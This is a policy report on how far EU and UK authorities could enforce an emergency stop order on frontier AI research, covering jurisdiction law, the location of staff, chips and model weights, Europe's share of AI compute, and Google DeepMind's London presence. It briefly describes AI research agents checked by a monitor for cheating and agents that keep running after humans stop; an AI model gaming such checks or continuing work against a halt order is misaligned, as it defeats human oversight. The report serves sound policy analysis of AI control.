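# Frontier AI research and computing power inside EU and UK jurisdiction

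## What does it mean for AI research to be inside a country's jurisdiction?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A few companies do most of this work, and some of their important research teams are in Europe. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, Mistral is based in Paris, and several American laboratories have offices in Europe. Europe has only a small part of the computing power used to build frontier AI.

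Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, property and conduct. It depends heavily on territory, so it fits poorly with work that a team can spread over several countries. If a European government or the European Union decided in a crisis that some AI research had to stop at once, it would turn to emergency law, the powers that let it act quickly outside normal legislation. It might then issue a stop order, which is an order to halt specified AI work or switch off specified machines. How much the order achieved would depend on which parts of the research were in Europe.

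### Models, weights and compute

A current AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does well at its tasks. The trained weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file, some supporting software and enough suitable chips can run the model. A copy works exactly as well as the original, and companies can move it between data centres over a network like any other file.

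Compute is the computing power of specialised AI chips, measured in number of chips, operations per second or electrical power. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best-known maker is the American company Nvidia. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of them at once. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026).

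Running a finished model is called inference. Each use takes far less compute than training, but many uses together can take a lot. Some inference serves customers, and some runs research agents, which are AI models that work through tasks on their own using tools such as a code editor and a web browser. Research compute is the computing power used for these agents, experiments and training runs, but not for serving customers. A company can often switch the same chips between research and serving customers, so the amount of research compute can change even if the number of chips doesn't.

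### How automated AI research works

AI research is largely experimental. A researcher proposes a change to the training data or method, tries it on a model and measures whether the model improved. In automated AI research, AI systems do much of the work of proposing, coding, running and judging these experiments.

An AI agent doing research works in a loop. It reads earlier results and proposes an experiment, which requires inference on a capable model and access to the laboratory's existing knowledge. It then writes the code, which requires more inference and usually the laboratory's own software. The code runs on a cluster, a group of linked chips, and needs training data and often the weights of an existing model to modify. The agent then has the new model tested, interprets the scores, records the outcome and proposes the next experiment.

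Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built a working version of this loop at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. They set agents to correct faults in small open models, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel, each choosing a method and writing it up as a short paper before any results were available. After an AI monitor had checked the code for cheating, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on a single Nvidia H200 chip and sent the new weights to a separate evaluator. All five agents could see the scores on a shared leaderboard. The process ran for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising.

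Even a loop this small can use chips in two places. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments, and gave each run one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Commercial models designed and coded the experiments. Most were reached through an API, which lets customers pay to use a model running on servers elsewhere. When Claude Opus 4.8 did both jobs, the API fees averaged $190 a run, while 40 hours on the H100 cost $100 at the assumed rate. That ratio would be different in a frontier laboratory, where experiments are far larger, but the agents' inference is a real expense there too. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher using coding agents consumed more than $600 of inference a day at the company's public prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile consumed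 more than $7,000.

By late 2026 such systems could match or beat experienced people on well-defined problems. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for eight research tasks and used the best human attempt at each as the standard. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning that it reached comparable scores with less than half the chip time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents took 6.4 hours on average, and their best methods beat the best ideas from 28 researchers on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had only one attempt each, while the agents' winning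 method was the best of roughly 150. According to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, agents inside the company put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday by mid-August, up from less than one in June. These figures do not measure how much the agents' work was worth.

People still do the parts of AI research that are hardest to score. OpenAI reports that its staff set research priorities and judge results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 final submissions from models and found none that relied on a newly invented component. Most adjusted or combined known methods. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method, which is often unknown in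 real research. The models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

So even with automation, AI research still depends on researchers to judge what to try next. But if a team stops work, the experiments it has already handed to agents can continue for hours or days.

### Four things that have a location

Jurisdiction over AI research depends on the location of four things it needs: people, machines, copies of weights and code, and companies with their directors. A single project can have each of these in a different country.

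Suppose a researcher lives in London and works for the British subsidiary of a Californian company. The researcher starts a hundred research agents from a laptop in London. The agents and their experiments run on chips in Texas, where the company also stores the weights and the code. The British authorities then order the project to stop.

| What the project needs | Where it is | What Britain could do on its own territory |
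|---|---|---|
| The researcher | London | Order the researcher to stop, and punish a refusal |
| The chips | Texas | Nothing directly |
| Weights and code | Texas, perhaps with copies elsewhere | Seize any copy held on a device or server in Britain |
| The company | A subsidiary in Britain, the parent in California | Bind the subsidiary and its assets, but not compel the parent in California |

If the researcher obeys and goes home, the agents in Texas keep running. The authorities might therefore order the researcher to send the command that shuts the agents down. This order to a person in London could have an effect in Texas, provided the parent company has left the researcher's login active, but a colleague in California could restart them a minute later.

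Companies can pause their own AI work without technical difficulty when they choose to. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had halted some training on its latest models after a security incident that summer. But the people able to order such a pause, and make it last, may all be in another country.

If the chips were in Britain and the staff in California, the authorities could cut the power and be sure that those machines had stopped. The company would still have its researchers and, if it had kept a copy elsewhere, its weights, so it could resume on any other chips it had to spare. Losing the cluster would still hurt the project more than losing one copy of the weights, because large clusters are expensive and slow to replace, while a spare copy of a file costs almost nothing.

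Companies are the least tangible of the four. A company exists under the law of the country that registered it, and a subsidiary is normally a separate legal person from its parent, with its own directors. Those directors need not live where the company is registered. A British subsidiary might have a director in California who owes duties under British law but whom British officers cannot arrest there.

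### Making a rule and enforcing it

That last case depends on a distinction in international law between making a rule and enforcing it. The classic authority is a 1927 judgment about a collision at sea.

On 2 August 1926 a French mail steamer, the Lotus, struck a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas off the island of Mytilene. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. The Lotus picked up survivors and continued to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities asked the officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested that only French courts could try a French officer for what he had done aboard a French ship, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice in The Hague.

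France argued that Turkey had to cite a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey answered that it could prosecute as long as no rule prohibited it. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey, and in its reasoning it separated two questions that the parties had treated as one.

Under the judgment, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom permits it. But international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to people, property and acts abroad, so long as they do so from their own territory and no specific rule forbids it. The judges also noted that the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which they treated as equivalent to Turkish territory.

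Many international lawyers now think the Lotus judgment gave states too much freedom to apply their laws to conduct abroad. They expect a state to show a real link to the conduct it regulates, such as the nationality of the person or harm within its territory. The judgment's limit on enforcement is still the ordinary rule, so a state's power to compel obedience, its enforcement jurisdiction, normally ends at its border. Turkey could punish Demons because he had come to Constantinople. If the Lotus had sailed straight back to Marseille, he could still have been guilty under Turkish law, but Turkish police could not have arrested him there.

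The UK Parliament could pass a law forbidding a Californian company to run a certain kind of experiment anywhere in the world. Such a law would be extraterritorial, meaning that it is intended to bind conduct or companies outside the territory of the state or union that made it. But British officials could not enter the company's data centre in Texas to enforce it. They would have to act through whatever the company had within their reach, such as staff, money or customers, or ask the American authorities for help.

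The EU is not a state and has no police force of its own. Its institutions can act inside France or Ireland because those countries agreed to it by treaty, which is the kind of permission the Lotus judgment allows for. If enforcing an EU decision requires physical force, a national authority generally has to provide it.

### Which countries are inside

This report covers the 27 EU member states and the United Kingdom, which do not form a single legal area. The UK left the EU in 2020, so a British minister's order has no force in Paris, and an order from the European Commission, the EU's executive, cannot by itself shut down a laboratory in London. Within the EU, a member state's emergency order normally applies only in that state, while an EU regulation applies in all 27. A company with offices in London, Paris and Dublin could face three national governments and the Commission, each with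 different powers.

Switzerland, Norway and Iceland are outside EU and UK jurisdiction. The boundary is less clear for Norway and Iceland because they belong to the European Economic Area, which extends much of the EU's market law to them. New EU laws take effect there only after a joint committee adds them to the agreement. The countries' own authorities and a separate supervisory body then enforce them, so the EU could not count on an urgent order reaching a Norwegian data centre in time. Switzerland is not in the Economic Area and deals with the EU through separate treaties.

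Iceland's voters rejected a return to EU membership talks by 52.8% to 47.2% in August 2026, which effectively ended the country's prospects of joining, according to Euronews' *Iceland says 'No'* (2026). A research office in Zurich or a cluster in northern Norway, though in Europe, is beyond the direct reach of a British or EU stop order, as are the chips in Texas.

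## How much of the world's AI compute is in the EU and the UK?

The EU and the UK together probably have between 2% and 5% of the world's AI compute, while the United States has about 75%. No authority publishes a count, and companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they keep at each site, so researchers infer the totals from satellite images, planning documents, chip sales and press releases.

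Published estimates are similar, although some cover only the EU and others all of Europe. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the EU's share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 at less than 5% and the American share at around 75%. *Nvidia CEO Encourages Europe's Lagging AI Sector, Encourages Data Center Buildout* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) gives Europe about 5% and the United States 75%. *Building liberal compute* (Grimm) puts Europe at 6%, China at 14% and the United States at 74%.

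Europe has many more data centres than these shares suggest. Yanatma's *Which country in Europe has the most data centres* reported 2,269 in the EU and 523 in the UK in 2025, against 5,427 in the United States. But most data centres run websites, company databases and other ordinary software, and a building with a few hundred servers counts the same as a campus with hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

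### How Europe 2031 made its forecast

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), which accompanies a scenario about AI and Europe's future, gives a more detailed estimate. The project used company press releases, trade publications, newspapers and existing datasets to build a database of existing and announced European AI data centres with at least 10 megawatts (MW) of power. It then added up the sites' capacity to estimate Europe's total for each year until 2031.

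The project calculated the share by comparing that capacity with a forecast for the whole world. In the forecast, world capacity grows from about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. Growth slows over the period from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

By this method, Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI compute today, down from 6% or 7% in early 2025. European capacity would reach about 2 GW by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031. Europe's share would rise to 8% in 2028, then fall to slightly above 5% in 2031. These projections assume that developers complete most of the projects they have announced and that European policy does not become more ambitious.

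The later figures depend heavily on a few very large projects. In AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026), the ten largest of the 101 publicly known projects account for more than half of the planned capacity. If two or three of those ten were not built, the 2028 peak might not happen.

The figures for 2026 are also hard to reconcile. If world capacity was 30 GW in January and is growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, it will be about 66 GW by the end of December. Europe's 2 GW would then be 3% of the total. Either Europe's share is falling well below 5% during the year, or the database is missing some sites.

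Europe 2031 acknowledges that the database could overcount or undercount compute. Developers may never build some of the announced sites, and other plans may not be public yet. The database also leaves out any AI chips in ordinary data centres, though the project expects there to be few. Cancelled sites can distort the forecast for 2031, but they matter much less for the estimate of what is already running, where the main risk is an undercount.

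The estimates are also not fully independent. Both Europe 2031 and Phillips-Robins and colleagues used data from Epoch AI, an American research group that tracks AI chips and data centres, so an error in that data could affect both.

### Why gigawatts and H100-equivalents give different shares

Europe 2031 measures compute by electrical power. Epoch AI also measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. It converts other chips by comparing their highest advertised speeds with the H100's for calculations with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. The newer Nvidia B200, for example, counts as about 2.5 H100s. The conversion is approximate because one chip's real advantage over another depends on the task.

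The two measures differ because some chips do far more computing with the same electricity. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's data on individual sites, lists a Google data centre at Waltham Cross, just north of London, with 124,000 H100-equivalents and 88 MW of IT power (the electrical power that the computers can draw, excluding cooling). A Huawei data centre at Horinger in China has slightly less computing power, at 117,000 H100-equivalents, but needs 242 MW.

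Measuring AI compute by power exaggerates China's share. Europe 2031 puts that share at 11.5% of the world total in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. A lower Chinese share raises everyone else's, but Europe's rises only slightly. If nothing else changed, a European share of 5% in gigawatts would become about 5.4% in H100-equivalents.

Europe 2031 argues that gigawatts are good enough for comparing Europe with the United States, since both use the same hardware. This is broadly right, but the age of the chips also matters. A Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, provides only about 101,000 H100-equivalents from 237 MW because its chips are older than those at Waltham Cross. A country that started buying AI chips recently could therefore have a larger share of computing power than of electrical power.

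### What belongs to the EU, the UK and their neighbours

In most of these estimates, "Europe" means the continent, including countries outside both the EU and the UK. This matters because Europe 2031 finds that most European AI compute is currently in the Nordic countries, two of which, Norway and Iceland, are outside the EU.

Norway probably accounts for much of the Nordic total. The data centre research company DC Byte (2026) found that customers rented more data centre space in Norway in 2025 than in any other Nordic country. Neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, led this demand because they wanted cheap, clean electricity.

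The published figures do not show how much to subtract. Europe 2031 forecasts that France will have 37% of European compute in 2031, and Norway and Germany 9% each, but it has no such breakdown for 2026. The UK's share is just as hard to work out. Subtracting the EU's "less than 5%" from Europe's "roughly 5%" would be meaningless, because the two numbers are rounded and come from different methods.

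Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Waltham Cross alone had nearly 0.8% of that. The UK's full share must have been larger but, given the totals for Europe, probably not by several percentage points.

Figures for total data centre capacity are of little help here because they don't separate AI chips from ordinary servers. The UK has approximately 2 GW of capacity, according to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). Europe as a whole had about 14.8 GW in 2025, according to Euronews (2026).

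Because of these uncertainties, the estimate for the EU and the UK together is a range of 2% to 5%. The upper end applies if the usual 5% estimate for Europe is still right and little of that capacity is in Norway. The lower end applies if Europe's share is the 3% implied by the power figures for late 2026 and as much as a third of that is outside the EU and the UK.

### The largest operating sites

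Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates a site's IT power in two ways. If the number and type of chips are known, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the power each chip's server draws. Otherwise, it often identifies the cooling equipment in satellite images and calculates how much heat it could remove. The first method is more reliable. About 80% of the time, Epoch's estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 88 MW could easily be 65 MW or 120 MW.

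The table lists five well-documented European sites, with Colossus 2 in the United States for comparison. Nobody has published a complete list of European sites. The figures for the first three sites and Colossus 2 come from Epoch. Those for the two public supercomputers are approximations based on their published chip counts and power use.

| Site | Location | Owner of the chips | Tenant or users | IT power | H100-equivalents | Use |
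|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Waltham Cross | Hertfordshire, UK | Google | Google, possibly including Google DeepMind | 88 MW | 124,000 | Not disclosed |
| CoreWeave Norway | Øvrebø, Norway (outside the EU) | CoreWeave | Possibly OpenAI | 42 MW | 51,000 | Not disclosed |
| Start Campus | Sines, Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft | 33 MW | 32,000 | Mainly business customers, according to the site's developer |
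| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | Public bodies | Scientists and some companies | About 16 MW | About 24,000 | Scientific computing and AI research |
| Isambard-AI | Bristol, UK | Public bodies | Researchers | About 5 MW | About 5,400 | AI and scientific research |
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, United States | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI and Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | Frontier AI |

JUPITER is a supercomputer at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German national research centre. The EU and Germany paid for it, and it opened in September 2025. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a graphics processor of the same generation as the H100. It was the first European computer to exceed a billion billion high-precision calculations per second. Scientists use it to train AI models and for other work such as climate simulation.

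The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 GH200 chips. The British government funded it, and it opened fully in July 2025. Isambard-AI and JUPITER are both large by the standards of university research, but Colossus 2 has about 270 times the computing power of Isambard-AI and about 60 times that of JUPITER.

The commercial sites are also small compared with the largest US sites. Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, has about 12 times the computing power of Waltham Cross. The next largest site by electrical power is the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. It has 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appeared to have less computing power than New Carlisle.

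Waltham Cross is also small compared with the largest training runs. OpenAI used at least 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra. If they were the GB200 chips that Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe at OpenAI's Texas site, the run needed roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, twice what Google has at Waltham Cross. A laboratory can still do valuable experiments with far fewer chips.

The four EU and UK sites in the table have about 185,000 H100-equivalents in total. By comparison, 3% of the 16 million operating worldwide at the end of 2025 would be 480,000, and 5% would be 800,000. Most AI chips in the EU and the UK are therefore probably at other sites, often in smaller clusters or rented parts of larger buildings. Epoch AI warns that data centres below 100 MW are hard to find and can add up to a significant total. A government would have to locate all the AI chips on its territory before it could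 switch them all off.

### Who owns the capacity and who rents it

A single site can involve several companies. At Sines, the developer Start Campus provides the buildings and power. Nscale, a British neocloud, owns the chips and rents them to Microsoft, which sells its customers services that run on them. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Øvrebø, where the Norwegian company Bulk Infrastructure provides the building and the American neocloud CoreWeave owns the chips. Epoch thinks OpenAI may be the customer but labels this speculative.

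Such arrangements are common in Europe. Analysys Mason's *Hyperscalers are building and leasing high-power data centre campuses* (2026) reported that hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own only a fraction of Europe's operating data centres. They also rent space in buildings owned by others, so a search for data centres under Microsoft's name would miss Sines.

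Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of their chips are in Europe, so Europe's share by location differs from the share that European companies own or control.

### How much of it is research compute?

No public dataset shows how much European compute goes to research and how much serves customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, but it does not separate research, training and inference or break the totals down by country.

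Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers, and systems such as those that choose social media posts and advertisements. According to Grimm, about half of OpenAI's compute in mid-2025 went to inference, which includes serving customers and can include running research agents.

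If Europe followed the same pattern, less than half of its AI compute would belong to frontier laboratories, and perhaps half of that would be used for research. With 5% of the world's AI compute, Europe would then have frontier research compute equal to about 1% of the world's total AI compute. This is an illustration, and the true figure could be several times larger or smaller.

Europe may host less research than this pattern implies. The trade publication Capacity quoted an executive involved in the Sines project as saying that Microsoft plans to use the project to provide its AI assistant, Copilot, to businesses in the EU. Grimm argues that European data and copyright laws make training there difficult, while demand for inference near customers will grow. Running voice assistants close to their users, for example, helps them respond quickly.

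A large company could move research onto its European chips if it needed to. The most important unknown is whether and how Google DeepMind uses the Waltham Cross site, where Google owns both the building and the chips. Epoch AI lists DeepMind as a possible user but has no firm evidence. About half of Google's AI compute worldwide goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI, and the rest supports DeepMind and other Google products. If DeepMind used Waltham Cross mainly for research, that one site could hold a large part of the frontier research compute in the UK.

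### Stargate in Norway and the UK

Stargate is OpenAI's programme to build very large data centres with partner companies. Its first European site was to be near Narvik in northern Norway. *Stargate Norway* (Crouse, 2025) reported a plan for about 100,000 Nvidia GPUs there, running on renewable energy.

OpenAI has since given up its leading role there. In April 2026, Nscale announced that Microsoft would rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs at the 230 MW campus, as ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reported. OpenAI said it would still use some of the capacity as a Microsoft customer.

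Construction has continued under the new arrangement. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) found no buildings in operation in July 2026, but projected 92 MW and 265,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year. That would give Narvik more than twice the computing power of Waltham Cross at about the same electrical power, and might be enough for a training run like the one for GPT-6 Astra. Norway is outside the EU and the UK, so the new capacity would raise Europe's share but not the EU's or the UK's.

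In September 2025, OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK, which might start with 8,000 GPUs and later grow to as many as 31,000. OpenAI put the plan on hold in April 2026, according to ITPro. Even 31,000 GPUs would be a modest cluster by American standards.

### Sines and other commercial projects

Sines, on Portugal's Atlantic coast, could become one of the largest AI sites inside the EU. According to Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026), the first building was finished in October 2024 but had no AI chips until early 2026. By April, workers had begun clearing land for a second building. Epoch expects it to open in September 2027 and bring the campus to 233 MW and 472,000 H100-equivalents, nearly four times the computing power of Waltham Cross.

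Microsoft has committed to much of this expansion. Nscale agreed to supply Microsoft with more than 66,000 Rubin GPUs at Sines, starting in late 2027 (Nscale, 2026). The campus has permits for 1.2 GW in total, and Start Campus aims to complete all six buildings by 2030.

Several smaller projects are under way in the Nordic members of the EU. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, plans to open a data centre in Lappeenranta, Finland, in 2027, according to Euronews. The developer Pure DC has started work on a 110 MW first phase at Seinäjoki, also in Finland. Pure DC's *Finland Seinäjoki (SJK01)* states that this phase is fully leased but does not name the tenants. In Sweden, Mistral has leased capacity in a new data centre at Borlänge. Kritik Bakis' *The Data Centers Have Arrived at the Edge of the Arctic Circle* (2026) counted this data centre among more than 50 in the Nordic countries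 that were under construction or soon would be.

In the UK, Nscale is developing a campus at Loughton, on the edge of London, with Microsoft as the announced customer. Nscale puts the campus's maximum power at 90 MW, about the same as at Waltham Cross.

### The French campuses

France has the largest plans of any European country. The biggest publicly announced campus is at Fouju, south-east of Paris. Its backers are Mistral, Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. In 2025 they announced a capacity of 1.4 GW and said that construction would begin in the second half of 2026 and the campus would start operating in 2028. The Japanese investor SoftBank also has a large project in France, and Nebius plans a 240 MW site near Lille.

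Little of this will affect Europe's share before 2028. How much France will eventually have is also unclear. Europe 2031 gives France 37% of nearly 21 GW in 2031, or almost 8 GW. AI World, describing the same forecast, gives France about 2.4 GW and 35.3% of the continent's total. Those two numbers imply only 6.8 GW for all of Europe, so at least one of them must measure something different from the figures in the original forecast.

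The announced dates may also slip. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a new data centre takes about two years from approval to first operation in the United States, and two to three years in most of the other countries they studied. Germany was the slowest of the ten. In their financial model, a year's delay costs a 100 MW American data centre about $540 million over its lifetime, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. Developers therefore have a strong reason to build wherever they can connect to power soonest.

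### The EU's AI gigafactories

The EU's programme for building AI compute began with "AI factories", public supercomputers with services for companies and researchers. Lockwood's *European sovereign AI* lists the first seven host countries, chosen in December 2024: Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain and Sweden. Some are building new machines, and others are upgrading or using existing ones.

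The next planned step is five "gigafactories" for training and running frontier models. Each would have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, about four times as many as an AI factory, according to interface, a European technology policy think tank. A €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the construction and equipment costs, and private investors would have to provide the rest.

Progress on the EU's AI gigafactories has been slow. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, the same month OpenAI's site in Texas received its first Nvidia chips. By December, the Texas site had about 100,000 chips running, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. The Commission later delayed the call again, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that no construction had begun by June 2026. Five gigafactories of the minimum size would have a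 total of 500,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of what Colossus 2 has now.

The programme may also lack customers. interface questions whether a shortage of compute is the main constraint on European AI. Grimm argues that Europe has no frontier laboratory to use the gigafactories, and that large companies such as Siemens and SAP do not need so much compute. Grimm would prefer Europe to attract American laboratories, which already need that much. No American laboratory has been announced as a gigafactory tenant.

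The EU also aims to triple its data centre capacity, as Euronews' *EU data centres* (2026) reported in November. The target covers data centres of every kind, so meeting it would not necessarily triple the EU's AI compute.

### Britain's AI Growth Zones

The British government has designated five AI Growth Zones to attract private developers, who get faster grid connections and lower energy bills there. The zones are in Oxfordshire, north-east England, north Wales, south Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland, and each must be able to support more than 500 MW of data centres. One planned campus, at Blyth in the north-east, would cost £10 billion and could have up to ten data centres, according to Clark and colleagues.

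A Growth Zone is only a designation, so the 500 MW is what an area could support, not what it already has. A zone can also lose an expected tenant, as the north-eastern zone did with Stargate UK, which was to have used a site there.

Electricity is the main obstacle. Developers can wait years for permission to connect to the grid, and Clark and colleagues cite an estimate that powering a data centre costs four times as much in the UK as in the United States. In October 2026 the government published a voluntary Data Centre Covenant, which offers quicker grid access to "strategic" projects that meet environmental and local investment standards. "Exceptionally strategic" projects may generate their own power while they wait, for example with gas turbines. The government estimates that the UK will need about 6 GW of data centre capacity of all kinds by 2030, three times what it has now.

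## What does Google DeepMind do in London?

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, is the largest frontier laboratory with headquarters in Europe. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for around $650 million. It became famous for AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis and John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. Google had a separate AI research group in the United States, Google Brain, which Jeff Dean co-founded in 2011. Cai reports in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* that Google merged the two groups in 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT caught it off guard. Hassabis became chief executive of the new Google DeepMind and Dean its chief scientist.

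The merged laboratory kept its London headquarters but also has a large base in Mountain View, California, where Google has its own headquarters.

### The British company

Google DeepMind is a business unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has staff in several countries. Its British company is DeepMind Technologies Limited. The merger with Google Brain had "no impact on the operations of the company", according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024.

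DeepMind Technologies is a wholly owned subsidiary of another British company, DeepMind Holdings Limited. Alphabet, in the United States, ultimately controls both. The American company Google LLC has promised in writing to support DeepMind Technologies financially.

The company does research for other Alphabet companies, which paid it £1,325 million for this in 2024, essentially all its revenue. Its two directors were Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, so neither Hassabis nor Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, was on the board.

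DeepMind Technologies owns almost no equipment. At the end of 2024 its physical assets were worth £176,000, all furniture and fixtures, and it had written its computers down to zero. It reported using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating that year, an average of about 0.84 MW. That is about 1% of the IT power of Google's data centre at Waltham Cross, so the company can't be running a large AI cluster of its own.

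Other Alphabet companies employ DeepMind Technologies' entire workforce, including its researchers, and charge it for the cost. The employer in Britain is probably Google UK Limited, which provides "marketing and research and development services" to the group, according to its *Statement of corporate governance arrangements*. When two unions asked to represent DeepMind's British staff in 2026, they sent the request to Google UK.

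A stop order addressed only to DeepMind Technologies would therefore bind a company with no AI chips or employees of its own. To be sure of reaching the researchers, the British government would also have to address the order to their employer or to the researchers themselves.

### How many people work in London?

Google DeepMind probably has between 1,000 and 2,000 staff in London, though the true number could be higher. Google does not publish a figure.

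The best evidence of how many people work at DeepMind in London comes from the union campaign. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) refers to "over 1,000 workers at DeepMind's London offices". *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that union recognition would cover around 1,000 people. These figures may not include everyone, because Google and the unions disagree about which staff the unions would represent.

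Hassabis suggested a larger number at a London event in April 2026, where he spoke of "having a big base here and thousands of researchers" (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*). That would mean at least 2,000 researchers in London, but he may have been describing the whole laboratory. Google DeepMind had about 6,000 staff worldwide in 2025 (Wikipedia, *Google DeepMind*). On these figures, between a sixth and a third of its staff work in London.

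Google's British workforce gives only an upper limit on the number of DeepMind staff in London. Google UK's *Binary Gender Pay Gap Report 2025/26* puts that workforce at about 7,700, including staff on YouTube, Search and Google Cloud. Google's new headquarters at King's Cross, Platform 37, has room for up to 4,500 people, according to the architects BDP, but it is for all of Google.

The accounts of DeepMind Technologies can't settle how many staff it has. They list £1,011.9 million in "staff costs and other related costs" for 2024, up 22% from 2023, but converting that to a headcount requires the average cost per person, and pay varies enormously among AI laboratories. Ingham (2026) reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff that year, at a cost of about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and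 share awards. At that rate, DeepMind's total would cover only about 430 people. The average would be about £1 million for 1,000 staff, or £500,000 for 2,000.

Even the 22% rise doesn't show that the workforce grew, since higher pay or more valuable share awards would have the same effect. The company's other costs fell from £564 million to £102 million in the same year, mainly because other Alphabet companies charged it less. Changes in how Alphabet divides costs among its subsidiaries can therefore change the figures in these accounts by hundreds of millions of pounds.

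The accounts show that Alphabet spends heavily on research staff through its British company. The spending, a billion pounds a year, is far too high for a sales office or a small outpost.

### Which frontier work happens in London?

London staff work on Gemini, but Google doesn't publish a breakdown of the work by office. Its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, for example, credits more than 3,000 contributors as the Gemini team at Google, without identifying their offices.

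Job notices are more specific. In July 2026 Google advertised for a research scientist in London to work on Gemini Diffusion. Most language models write one small piece of text at a time, but a diffusion model starts with random noise and refines a whole block of text in several passes, which can be much faster. The scientist would design new model architectures, test them at large scale and help other teams put the results into products, according to Google's *Research Scientist, Gemini Diffusion, DeepMind* (2026). This is frontier research, although Gemini Diffusion is only one branch of the Gemini programme.

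The union campaign is further evidence that London staff work on Gemini. The Communication Workers Union said its plans included "research strikes", in which staff would refuse to work on core products such as the Gemini assistant.

London's scientific teams have also been moving towards Gemini. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original AlphaFold paper over the previous year. Some went to Gemini projects and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Several leading members of the AlphaFold team had been based in London.

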